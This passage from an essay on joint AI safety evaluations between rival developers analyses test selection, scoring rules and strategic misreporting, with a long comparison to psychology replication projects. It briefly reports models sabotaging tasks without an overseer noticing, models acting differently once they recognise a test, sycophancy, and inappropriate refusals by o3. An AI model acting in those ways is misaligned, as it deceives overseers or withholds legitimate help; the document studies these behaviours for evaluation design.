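The effect was visible in another test, where the model had to tutor a math student without giving away the answer. With the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75, but OpenAI used only the system-message results for the comparison with Claude. This made the conditions more alike, but it removed a protection that OpenAI's customers would have, so the test was less like real use of its models. Developers could reasonably disagree about which comparison is fairer, but OpenAI decided alone and chose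 the one less favorable to itself.

Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models raised the same difficulty. Most ran on text-based software that did not use the models as OpenAI recommends, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some also relied on writing the opening of a model's reply for it, which OpenAI's interface did not let outsiders do.

#### Pass marks

OpenAI's report sets no overall pass mark for the Claude models, and Anthropic expressed its conclusions as degrees of concern. This avoided a conflict between the two companies' thresholds. But each test still needed a rule for what counted as a failure, and whoever wrote the test chose that rule.

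For the questions about real people, a whole answer counted as a hallucination if a single detail was wrong. For jailbreaks, OpenAI's main score measured resistance to the most harmful tenth of attempts, which suits a developer worried about a determined attacker more than one worried about average behaviour. OpenAI also picked its 60 requests from areas that its own policies prohibit. A developer with different policies could regard some of the "failures" as acceptable answers.

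In one test, the system message told the model to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then reported that a friend seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model abandoned verse and gave plain medical advice, so the test marked them all as failing. OpenAI wrote that such cases are rightly seen as successes. Because every model failed, this test did not affect their ranking, but it would have mattered if the companies had agreed on a maximum failure rate. They would have needed an exception for emergencies and a definition of an emergency.

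The poem case was easy because the right answer was obvious. In a separate project, Anthropic helped generate more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. Any large set of tests is likely to include behaviour that one developer intends and another counts as a failure.

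#### Reading the results

The Claude models' high refusal rate in the hallucination tests could count as caution or as lost usefulness, and OpenAI described it as both. The models declined to answer when uncertain, which often prevented false statements but left many questions unanswered. On a set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so their ranking depends heavily on how much the scoring penalizes wrong answers.

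Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. If a share p of a model's answers are right, it averages p − c(1 − p) points per answer. If two models have the same p, the one that answers more often scores higher when c is less than p/(1 − p) and lower when c is greater.

In an invented example, two models take a 100-question test, and each is right on half the questions it answers. The first answers 30, with 15 right and 15 wrong. The second answers 90, with 45 right and 45 wrong. A right answer earns one point. If a wrong answer loses half a point, the first model scores 7.5 and the second scores 22.5. If a wrong answer loses two points, they score −15 and −45. The winner changes when the penalty passes one point, though the models' answers are the same. A company that fears confident falsehoods and one that fears useless assistants could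 each choose a penalty in good faith and announce opposite results.

Anthropic's half of the evaluation made OpenAI's o3 look overcautious. It refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme test scenarios, the highest rate of any model, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. The 70% figure came from factual questions that a model may be right not to answer, so the two results are compatible. But a reader who saw only one company's half could conclude that the other company's model refuses too much.

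The sabotage results could also be read in two ways. The Claude models succeeded more often at harming a task without an overseer noticing, but mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. Once Anthropic adjusted for this, o4-mini appeared relatively effective. The raw success rate is more useful for judging how much damage a model could do, and the adjusted rate for judging whether it is unusually good at evading oversight. Anthropic reported both, so readers could apply their own priorities.

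Readers will find it harder to correct for the grader. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations and acknowledged that this could introduce bias. If Claude's training leads it to judge some kinds of behaviour more harshly than others, Anthropic's priorities could affect thousands of scores without anyone at Anthropic intending it.

#### Publication

The companies published their findings at the same time, on 27 August 2025. OpenAI had seen at least some of Anthropic's results beforehand, since its own report discussed what it had learned from them. Each report gave one company's account of the other's models, and readers could compare the two. If only one report had appeared, that company's priorities would have dominated everything the public learned, no matter how evenly the companies had divided the testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to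 Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies neared a further deal in 2026, but it fell through at the contract stage.

In an outside review, one side can hold the power to dominate this stage without using it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their work for METR. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic's conduct in this case, but we can't tell from one publication what would have happened if the review had been more damaging. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

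Apollo Research has negotiated a different kind of right for a four-month project inside OpenAI. It may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If such a right covers restrictions on publication, it gives readers some idea of whose priorities they are seeing, even if the restrictions remain.

### Could a balanced evaluation be worse?

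A company with sound priorities may object that giving its partner an equal say wastes effort on minor threats. Suppose two companies can run 20 tests in total. A wants 18 on biological weapons and two on sycophancy, while B wants the reverse. An even split gives each subject ten. If A is right that biological weapons could kill thousands while sycophancy mostly annoys people, the compromise moves eight tests to the less serious threat.

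The objection is a sound argument against equal shares, but an evaluation can avoid domination without them. One that gives B's priorities four of its 20 tests passes the check at the stage of choosing tests. The companies can also adjust for cost, since an equal number of tests could divide the budget very unequally. Simulated conversations may need little beyond computing time, while a study of whether novices can carry out laboratory work needs volunteers, supervisors and months of preparation.

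A company also may not be able to reliably tell in advance which threats are minor. In 2025, Anthropic was more concerned about sycophancy and misuse in most of the models than about sabotage, although sycophancy sounds trivial by comparison. Some models had encouraged users who appeared to be losing touch with reality. The more severe threat may still deserve most of the effort, because a small chance of a catastrophe can outweigh a common but limited harm. But one company's confidence in its ranking of threats is a poor reason not to test for the other's concerns at all.

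A deeper problem is that both companies may overlook the same danger, even when their priorities are balanced. The check only detects whether each side's priorities make a difference, so the evaluation can pass at every stage and still miss that danger.

Combining two companies' lists of risks helps only to the extent that the lists omit different things. In a hypothetical case where each company overlooks one serious risk in five, together they would overlook one in 25 if their omissions were independent, but still one in five if their omissions were identical. The 2025 exercise suggests that the omissions are far from independent, since OpenAI found many of Anthropic's tests "closely aligned" with its own research agenda.

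The two halves also shared a weakness, since both relied heavily on artificial situations. OpenAI saw some models reason that they were probably in a test. Anthropic warned in its 2026 case studies of misbehaviour by several developers' models that a model may act differently if it recognises an evaluation. If models behave better when they notice, both companies' results will be too reassuring, and their agreement will make the error more convincing.

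Open-ended testing is a partial remedy because it does not start from a fixed list of failures. Anthropic used it in its automated investigations in 2025, although an investigator built by one of the companies may reflect that company's assumptions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and adds monitoring of models during training and use and deliberate attempts to make their alignment fail.

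An outsider can also examine the tests themselves. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). That project covers only one company's tests. A similar review of two partners' combined list, before testing begins, would address their shared blind spot more directly than dividing control between them any further, though the outsider would add blind spots of its own.

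## Choosing the tests

Two developers planning a joint evaluation will usually want to run more tests than they have time for, so they need a rule for choosing. AI developers have tried only the simplest arrangement, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each chose which of its own tests to run in 2025. The other rules in this section come from fields such as labour arbitration, divorce settlements and city budgeting, and it is an inference that they could work for AI evaluations.

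To compare the rules, suppose developers A and B have 100 working days and five candidate tests. Each has divided 100 points among the tests to express its threat priorities.

| Test | Cost in days | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Hacking | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Sabotage of oversight | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Jailbreaks | 20 | 15 | 15 |

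Running every test would take 150 days. Both developers care about biology, but sabotage matters more to A and manipulation more to B. A selection's value to each developer is the sum of the points that developer gave the tests in it.

The next table shows which tests six rules select if both developers are honest and break ties in favor of the hacking test.

| Rule | Tests selected | Days | Value to A | Value to B |
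|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | Sabotage, jailbreaks, hacking | 80 | 65 | 45 |
| Alternating picks, A first | Sabotage, biology, hacking | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| One strike each | Biology, hacking, jailbreaks | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Nash bargaining | Biology, hacking, sabotage | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Equal shares | Biology, jailbreaks, hacking | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| One protected test each, plus biology | Sabotage, manipulation, biology | 100 | 70 | 60 |

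### Quotas, turns and strikes

Under equal quotas, each developer decides alone how to spend 50 days. A biology test would take 40 of those days, so A gets more from testing sabotage and jailbreaks instead, and B gets more from testing hacking and jailbreaks. If they choose in secret, both plan a jailbreak test and neither tests biology, although biology is B's top priority and A's second.

Talking to each other helps, but the benefits are uneven. Once B knows that A will cover jailbreaks, B's best remaining choice is to pay for biology. A then gets 80 points and B gets 50. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the other to pay for the expensive test they both want. They could avoid this by paying for shared concerns out of a common fund before dividing the rest.

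With alternating picks, the developers take turns until the budget runs out. A takes sabotage, B takes biology and A takes hacking. But if B takes manipulation instead of biology, A has 40 days left to spend and will choose biology itself. B still gets 60 points, and manipulation, its distinctive concern, stays in the evaluation. The rule therefore rewards a developer for leaving shared concerns to its partner. The order of picks can also matter, so the partners would need to toss a coin for the first turn.

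With striking, each developer instead crosses out the test it least wants, so A removes manipulation and B removes sabotage. The other three tests fit the budget, but they cover neither developer's distinctive concern. Striking makes sense for choosing an arbitrator, because someone whom either side deeply distrusts will probably be a poor one, but a test that a developer dislikes may be the one its model needs.

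People also strike dishonestly, because a strike is wasted on an option the other side will remove anyway. De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight tested this with 158 students in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*. In one version, pairs of students faced five options, and each student struck two and ranked the other three. Only 26% to 50% did so truthfully, depending on how the two students' preferences clashed. In up to 19% of cases, both students would have preferred a different option to the one they ended up with.

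The researchers also tried shortlisting, in which one player names three of the five options and the other picks one of them. In at most 11% of cases, pairs ended up with an option that was worse for both players than another available one, and shortlisting did clearly better overall for three of the four sets of preferences. Developers could choose one test this way, with A proposing three hacking tests and B picking one. Each pair of students chose a single option, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how to choose a whole programme of tests.

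### Rules that use points

The Nash bargaining solution selects the set of tests within budget that has the highest product of the two sides' values. Biology, hacking and sabotage score 80 × 60 = 4,800, and no other set scores more than 4,200. The rule never selects a set if another is better for one side and no worse for the other, because the other set's product would be higher. It also never selects a set that is worth nothing to one side if another has value for both, because the product would be zero. Doubling all of B's points would not change the selection.

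Strictly, the rule multiplies each side's gain over what it would get without a deal, and the example assumes that both would get zero. If they would get equal quotas instead, with values of 65 and 45, the rule still selects the same three tests.

However, this choice of tests drops manipulation. B's point total doesn't reflect this loss, because B values hacking and manipulation equally. But A has its own reasons to test for hacking and almost none to test for manipulation, so if B gives up the manipulation test here, manipulation may go untested altogether.

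The rule also rewards lying. Suppose B reports 10 points for biology, 35 for hacking, 55 for manipulation and none for the other two. The highest product is now 50 × 100 = 5,000, for biology, hacking and manipulation. B's true value rises from 60 to 80, while A's falls from 80 to 50 and its sabotage test is dropped. The lie works because B can count on A's points to keep biology in, so it puts more of its own points on other tests.

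B needs to know A's priorities fairly well for this to work. The runner-up is hacking, sabotage and manipulation, with a product of 4,950. If A had moved one point from hacking to sabotage, the runner-up would have won, leaving B with a true value of 55, less than it could get by being honest. But B could reduce the risk by moving five points from manipulation to biology in its false report. Sealed reports make lying harder, though each developer can still get a good idea of its partner's report from the partner's published risk taxonomy.

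If A also lies, reporting 30 points for biology and 70 for sabotage, and B repeats its false report, the rule selects biology, sabotage and manipulation.

#### Equal shares

Some cities use participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget. One rule for counting those votes, the method of equal shares, divides the budget equally among the voters, who then form coalitions to buy projects (*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, 2023).

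In the example, A and B start with 50 days each. The rule looks for the price per point, ρ, at which the two can jointly pay for a test:

min(ρ × A's points, A's remaining days) + min(ρ × B's points, B's remaining days) = cost

The method picks the test with the lowest ρ, then recalculates with the days left. Biology and jailbreaks both take about 0.67 days per point, so they go first. Each developer contributes 20 days to biology and ten to jailbreaks, which leaves it with 20. Hacking is next at 0.75, with A contributing 11.25 days and B 18.75. Sabotage ranks lower because it takes 30 days, so A can't cover it alone and B would have to contribute ten days to a test it values at five points. B has the same problem with manipulation. After hacking, the developers have ten days left between them, which is too few for either test.

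Both distinctive concerns therefore drop out, even though the method is designed to be proportional. The guarantee that *An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) gives for approve-or-reject ballots explains why. If a group of voters agrees on a set of projects that its share of the budget would cover, at least one member must get as many approved projects as the set contains. A developer with half the budget is a group of one, so the guarantee protects how many of its approved tests are funded, but not any particular test.

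A known weakness of this method is that it can leave much of the budget unspent. In real elections it allocates only 45% of the budget on average, according to *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024). Organisers usually add a second procedure to spend the rest, such as raising everyone's share step by step and rerunning the method.

Equal shares can also reward exaggeration. If A reports 80 points for sabotage, 20 for biology and none for anything else, the rule selects sabotage, then biology, then jailbreaks, and B alone funds the jailbreak tests. Measured by each side's true priorities, A's value rises from 60 to 80 and B's falls from 70 to 50.

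#### Adjusted winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised adjusted winner to divide goods between two parties, for example in a divorce. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes its two phases. Each item first goes to the party that gives it more points. The party with the higher total then hands items over, starting with those the two parties value most similarly, until the totals are equal. At most one item has to be split.

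In the example, A would get sabotage and biology, and B would get hacking, manipulation and jailbreaks, giving each side 65 points. But the procedure divides the tests without choosing among them, so it hands out all five, which together take 150 days. A test also differs from a house in a divorce because both developers can read the result, whoever "owns" the test. Adjusted winner is better suited to deciding which developer should lead the building of each test once they have chosen the tests.

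If both parties are honest, neither would prefer the other's share, and no other division would make one better off without making the other worse off. But a party that knows its partner's points can gain by nearly copying them. Suppose B reports 31 for biology, 16 for hacking, 33 for sabotage, 6 for manipulation and 14 for jailbreaks, each within two points of A's figure. B's figures are slightly higher than A's for the three tests B wants most. After the adjustment, B keeps hacking, manipulation and about 95% of biology, which are worth 78.5 points by its true valuation, instead of 65. A gets 51.5. The damage is limited because an honest party always gets at least half of its own points, whatever the other reports.

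### Why no rule is cheat-proof

A better formula for combining the developers' preferences cannot fully remove their incentive to lie about them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's result that, with at least three possible outcomes, broad classes of voting rules can be manipulated unless a single voter determines the outcome. De Clippel and colleagues note the same problem in choosing an arbitrator, where honesty is always the best policy only if the procedure lets one side decide.

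A rule that completely prevents developers from reporting strategically could therefore let one of them dominate. The theorem does not cover every procedure, and it does not imply that someone can gain by lying in every case or that all rules are equally easy to exploit. A practical rule should limit how much a developer can lose when its partner lies.

### Protected tests

A protected test is one that a developer nominates and its partner cannot remove. If A protects the sabotage test and B protects the manipulation test, they have 40 days left, and both do best by spending them on biology. A then gets 70 points and B gets 60.

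In points alone, this is slightly worse than the honest Nash selection, since A loses ten points and B gains none. But the loss seems worth accepting to keep testing for manipulation, in case A has underrated that threat.

Protecting tests also makes lying less attractive in this example. If the developers fix their protected tests and use the Nash rule for the remaining 40 days, B's original false report leads the rule to select hacking instead of biology. B's true value then falls to 55, so it does better by telling the truth. Even if a different lie helped B, it could not remove A's sabotage test.

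The developers would have to limit how long a protected test could take, because one that took 90 days would crowd out nearly everything else. They would also need to agree on what changes the partner can demand, since B could leave A's test on the list but insist on a version too easy for any model to fail. AI developers have not tried protected tests in this form. The closest precedent is the 2025 exercise, in which each company fully controlled its half.

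### Drawing from a shared bank

Developers could also pool all their proposed tests and draw some at random after they have settled on the models to be tested. Training a model to pass would take more effort because neither side would know beforehand which tests would be drawn. Random selection would also keep either side from removing a particular test because it was awkward for them.

A developer could still fill the bank with near-copies of its favourite tests. If developer A contributes 90 tests and developer B contributes ten, a random draw of ten will include one of B's on average, and about a third of draws will include none. The simple remedy is to draw a fixed number from each developer's contributions. Even then, a random draw can miss the most important test. It is safer to choose the threats by some other rule and then pick at random among several tests for each threat.

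Another way to shorten a long list is to find a subset that ranks models much as the full list does. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely. With a "group size" of ten, for example, if 23 of 100 tests rank a model first, at least two tests in the subset must also rank it first. The same rule applies to the top two places, the top three and so on. An extended version lets users specify groups of tests that must be represented, which could be each developer's nominations.

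This method needs results from the whole bank, so developers could use it only after running some models, perhaps older ones, on every test in it. It also reproduces any imbalance in the bank, so if A wrote nine-tenths of the tests, a faithful subset will mostly reflect A's concerns.

### Nominating a test because the rival will fail it

All these rules depend on developers nominating tests for threats they care about. But a developer can often run tests privately on a rival's public model before nominating any. Suppose developer A runs 50 equally important tests on its own model and developer B's, and each model fails ten, with no connection between the failures. On average, B's model alone will fail eight. If A nominates those eight, B's model will fail every test in the evaluation and A's will fail none, although the two models are equally safe across the full set.

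In its 2025 scheming tests, OpenAI noticed that each model did especially well or especially badly on particular subsets. A developer that knew about those subsets could have produced almost any ranking it wanted by choosing among them. There is no evidence that either company did this, and some of OpenAI's tests were biased against its own models.

Each company should be allowed to nominate tests that its rival is likely to fail, because finding such failures is one of the main reasons to involve a rival. But the nominating company should treat the same failure as serious in its own models. Its partner could ask for evidence that it does, such as an entry in a risk taxonomy that predates the evaluation, or a past decision in which the company used a similar test. Requiring this evidence for every nomination would exclude new threats, so it should not be compulsory.

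Running each test on both companies' models is sensible but does not solve the problem, because A has already picked tests that its own model passes. It would help more if each developer disclosed every test it had already run on its partner's models, along with the results. In the example above, "eight failures out of eight" would become "ten failures out of 50".

Partners cannot easily verify such a declaration, so they could also have someone else write new scenarios once both lists are final. A would nominate sabotage and describe the kind of situation it had in mind. It could still choose a subject on which it knew B's model was weak, but it could no longer choose the individual tests that B's model failed.

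### Places for threats that neither side nominated

Protected tests help only with threats that at least one developer has noticed. To look for others, the partners could reserve part of the budget for tests chosen by an outsider, such as a government institute. The outsider would need to see the combined list to find what was missing. Neither developer should be able to veto these tests on the grounds that the threat is unimportant, because a threat that both have overlooked will probably seem unimportant to both. They could still object to a test that was dangerous or unaffordable.

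The outsider would fill those places according to its own priorities, which is acceptable if there are few places and the developers choose the outsider together. If they cannot agree on anyone, they could pick a risk at random from a list that neither wrote, such as the one in the EU's code of practice, and skip any that their tests already cover. This is cheaper, but it will not find threats that regulators have also missed.

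Reserving a place for an unknown threat can displace a much larger test because tests come in large units. If A and B set aside ten of their 100 days, they would have 30 left after their two protected tests, too few for the 40-day biology test they both wanted. They would have to run hacking instead, and the value of the selection would fall to 55 for each of them. They would do better to agree on the reserve before fixing the overall budget, or to look for a smaller biology test.

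### How one combined score brings domination back

Suppose the developers run a balanced set of tests on two models. Model X fails 2% of the sabotage tests and 12% of the jailbreak tests, while Model Y fails 6% of the sabotage tests and 4% of the jailbreak tests. These figures are also invented. Anyone who wants a single score must decide how much each kind of failure counts.

| Weight on sabotage / jailbreaks | Model X | Model Y | Lower failure score |
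|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 4.0 | 5.6 | X |
| 50 / 50 | 7.0 | 5.0 | Y |
| 20 / 80 | 10.0 | 4.4 | Y |

Whoever decides how much each test counts can decide which model wins. A developer could let its partner choose a protected test, then give that test so little weight that the result didn't affect the conclusion.

Equal weights favour Y, even though they may look like a neutral compromise. Y leads by eight percentage points on jailbreaks, while X leads by only four on sabotage, so jailbreaks have twice as much influence on the gap between the averages. X comes out ahead only if sabotage gets more than two-thirds of the weight.

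Developers can also set weights without meaning to. If they run 400 sabotage scenarios and 100 jailbreak attempts and count all the failures together, X fails 20 of the 500 tests (4.0%) and Y fails 28 (5.6%), the same rates that 80/20 weights would give. A company that adds more scenarios on its favourite subject therefore changes the score.

Conflicts like the one between X and Y are normal. *aiXamine* (2026) reports results for 121 models on 46 tests of safety, security and privacy, and no model was best on every dimension.

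#### Benchmarks as elections

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark with several tasks as an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only each task's ranking of the models.

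Zhang and Hardt tested how fragile the averages were by replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This should keep the models in the same order on that task but shrink the gaps between them, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of changes that would disturb the overall ranking most. On one popular leaderboard with six tasks and 100 models, they could move a model by about 45 places without reducing any task's weight by more than half.

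Across seven benchmarks that average scores, the overall rankings were more fragile when individual tasks ranked the models more differently. The correlation was 0.96 on one measure of fragility and 0.77 on another. These benchmarks mostly test ability, not safety, and the search was for the worst case. Even so, if developers choose tests that cover very different threats, those tests will probably rank models differently, which makes a combined score depend more heavily on the weights.

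Counting wins instead of averaging scores avoids some of these problems but creates others. X wins on sabotage and Y wins on jailbreaks, so they tie, and whoever adds a third test may decide the winner. With three or more models, the order of two models can also depend on which others are in the comparison. Zhang and Hardt use a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to show that no method based only on rankings can avoid every such defect for all possible results. In one of their examples, two models tie for first place until a fourth model is added, even though the original three stay in the same order on every task.

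The method of combining results also affects how easily a developer can cheat by training its model on the tests. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of 24 tasks a developer would need to train on to rank first in a collection of 4,507 models. The median was 13 if the benchmark averaged the scores and 22 if it ranked models by their average win rate against the others. But with only two models, ranking by win rate is the same as taking a majority vote across tasks, so the developer needs to win just over half of them. Two companies that each submit one model would therefore lose most of the protection that ranking by win rate offers.

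Combining rankings sometimes works. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark that covers 57 school and professional subjects and measures speed and length of output as well as accuracy. In 51 subjects, it finds a set of three measures and three models for which majority voting goes in a circle, with the first model beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. It also identifies conditions that rule out such cycles. One is that the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each measure, one model ranks highest and the others rank lower the further they are from it in either direction. This condition held for every subject in about 41% of the combinations of models and measures tested.

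Developers could check for such a pattern before they publish a ranking. The pattern would make the ranking consistent, but it would not show that the tests deserved equal votes. Tests for sabotage and jailbreaks would each get one vote, just as measures of speed and accuracy do in this system. A developer that considers one of those threats far more serious than the other has no reason to accept equal votes.

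The developers can publish a useful comparison without a combined score by reporting the failure rates for each threat separately, along with the weight at which the ranking changes. Readers would then see that X does better than Y overall only if sabotage counts at least twice as much as jailbreaks. A and B could each add the weights they would use, preferably ones they wrote down before seeing the results.

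## Who writes and approves the test protocol

If developer A nominates a sabotage test for developer B's model, someone still has to write the protocol, which covers the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use, the number of runs, the rule for discarding faulty runs and the definition of a failure. A understands the threat being tested. B understands its own model and would notice a setup that misuses it, so B's help could make the result more accurate. B might also accept the result more readily, because it could hardly complain about a method it had approved. B's help might bring only one of these benefits.

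AI developers have not tested whether it brings either. Psychologists have come closer to testing this, because many of their attempts to repeat famous experiments failed and the original researchers often blamed the protocol.

### How a many-labs project runs

The organisers of a many-labs project choose a published effect, usually one that is influential or in doubt. They obtain the original materials, write a protocol that every site will follow, and often ask the original authors or other experts to review it. They then register the protocol publicly before anyone sees data. Laboratories sign up, commit to a minimum number of participants, run the experiment and send in their results.

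Each laboratory's result becomes an effect size. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, so d = 0.5 means that the groups differ by half a standard deviation. The organisers then usually pool the results as a weighted average:

pooled d = Σ(wᵢ × dᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

Here sᵢ is the standard error of laboratory i's result, and τ² is the estimated variance of the true effect between laboratories. More precise results get more weight, though the weights become more equal as τ² grows. In one project with 36 laboratories, the results ranged from −0.29 to 0.83. The highest came from a site with only 22 usable participants, so its result got less than 1% of the weight.

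The first Many Labs project, published in 2014, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Many Labs 2, published in 2018, tested 28 effects on 15,305 people in 125 samples. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) counts 10 successful replications out of 13 in the first project and 14 out of 28 in the second. In both projects, the results depended more on the effect being tested than on the laboratory testing it.

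### Protocols revised by experts

The Reproducibility Project: Psychology repeated 100 published studies. In 11 cases, the replication team collected data without resolving the original authors' concerns about the design, and only one of those 11 replications succeeded. Critics of the project cited the unresolved concerns as a likely reason for the failures.

Ebersole and colleagues tested this explanation. For 10 of the 11 studies, they ran both the earlier replication protocol and a new version revised to meet the original researchers' concerns. A journal editor sent the new versions out for review, in many cases to the original researchers, and the teams made the changes that reviewers considered important and that they had the resources to make. The 59 sites tested 13,955 people. Where possible, each site randomly assigned participants to one of the two versions.

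The revisions made almost no difference on average. The researchers measured effects as correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1. The revised protocols produced effects larger by 0.002 in one analysis and 0.014 in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The median effect was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the earlier ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

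Revising the protocol raised the effect in some studies and lowered it in others. One study had originally found that people are more willing to reconcile after a conflict if the other party meets their psychological needs. The earlier protocol asked participants to imagine an employee who had taken leave for a honeymoon. The team worked with students to develop a revised version, which described a student whose roommate wanted them to move out. The effect rose from 0.02 under the earlier protocol to 0.09 under the revised one, still below the 0.27 in the original study. In a study of racial attitudes, the team moved the experiment from Italian sites to American ones in response to the original authors' concerns, and the effect went in the wrong direction, from 0.05 to −0.16.

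Other researchers also could not predict which protocols would work. Thirty-one of them bet on the outcomes, and their bets had almost no correlation with the results. They expected either version to succeed about three times in ten.

Expert advice may still be useful. Several of these ten studies may have been incapable of showing whether it helps, because no protocol can reveal an effect that does not exist. The earlier protocols also came from competent teams that had used original materials and had already received some informal review. The experiment therefore tested whether a further round of advice improves a careful protocol, rather than comparing experts with novices.

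#### Advice for some sites and not others

Many Labs 4 compared sites that followed a protocol developed with the original authors' advice with sites that worked out their own from the published description. All of them ran a classic experiment from terror management theory, which holds that thinking about death makes people defend their culture's values more strongly. Participants wrote about either their own death or a neutral subject, then judged essays for and against the United States.

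In the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4*, 21 laboratories collected data from 2,220 people and failed to replicate the effect, with or without the original authors' involvement. The pooled effect was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The organisers called the experiment uninformative about the value of the original authors' advice, for the same reason that limits Many Labs 5.

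Tom Pyszczynski, one of the original authors, disputed the result. In *A Word of Caution about Many Labs 4* (2020), he and two colleagues argued that the organisers had departed from their registered plan by including sites with fewer than 40 participants per condition. Without those sites, they found the predicted effect at the sites that had received advice. The final paper (2022) applied a stricter exclusion rule, which left 17 laboratories and 1,550 people, and still reported no overall effect.

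Another team reanalysed the data under many combinations of exclusion rules and statistical assumptions. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect, according to *Preprint*, a summary on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles. The organisers' choice of rule is therefore unlikely to have created the null result, though this doesn't excuse a departure from the plan. The original authors' advice had not led to agreement on the result, and the argument was about a part of the protocol that has little to do with the psychology of death.

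### What approval meant in the ego-depletion replication

In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just used it do worse on the next task that requires it. By 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues had pooled the published experiments and found an average effect of d = 0.62. Other researchers reanalysed the evidence, correcting for journals' preference for positive findings, and found an effect close to zero. Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis then organised a replication across many labs to resolve the disagreement.

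Hagger asked Baumeister for suggestions, and Baumeister nominated several procedures that had worked for years. The organisers rejected them all because the project could use only computerised tasks that did not depend on culture or language. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) write in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that they felt pressure to find something quickly and suggested a newer task that met the requirements. Chandra Sripada and colleagues had used it successfully in one published study. Hagger and Chatzisarantis wrote the protocol "in close consultation" with Sripada and his co-author Daniel Kessler, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*.

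Participants watched words appear on a screen. The control group pressed a button whenever a word contained the letter "e", while the depletion group pressed it only if the "e" was not next to another vowel. Everyone then did a second task with conflicting cues. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Drummond and Philipp, 2017), a commentary on the dispute, explains that depleted participants should have had slower and more variable reaction times. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports an effect of d = 0.04 across 23 laboratories and 2,141 people, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

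The two sides describe the approval differently. Hagger (2021), in *Developing an open science 'mindset'*, writes that Baumeister's group, Sripada and Kessler "duly obliged" when he asked them to support the protocol. A participating researcher quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Replication Crisis in Psychology* wrote that "all us experts signed off on this replication" and thought it a fair test. Baumeister and Vohs agree that they approved it, but say they meant "Sure, go ahead" and did not consider it a definitive test of their theory. Nobody in either of their laboratories had ever used the procedure. In a later essay, *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister adds that he had passed the task on "not knowing anything about it".

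These accounts are mostly compatible. Someone can agree that a study should go ahead without thinking it a good test, and can think it a good test without promising to change their mind if it fails. Nobody seems to have asked Baumeister and Vohs which of these they meant. They also had a reason to keep quiet, because they worried that objecting to the only available method would suggest they lacked confidence in the effect. They expected the effect to be strong enough to show up even with a weak method.

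#### Objections after the data

Baumeister and Vohs objected mainly that the computerised version of the task left out a step. In the usual paper version, participants first cross out every "e" on a page, which gives them a habit they must override when the rules get harder. The computerised version began with the harder rules, so in their view there was no impulse to control. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, likewise argued that the replication had kept only one of the original task's three main features.

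Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, replied that participants under time pressure still had to suppress an urge to respond to every "e", and that earlier researchers had found depletion without the habit-forming step. They also pointed out that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect, so the project was not run by sceptics.

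Both sides have a plausible case, but Baumeister and Vohs could have raised the missing habit before any laboratory tested anyone, because it was part of the design. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* doubted that they would have questioned the task if the results had been positive. Baumeister and Vohs's other objection did depend on data, because participants had found the task frustrating but not tiring, which suggested that it had failed to deplete them. The two sides could still have agreed beforehand on how tired participants had to be for the experiment to count.

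#### The proponents' own test

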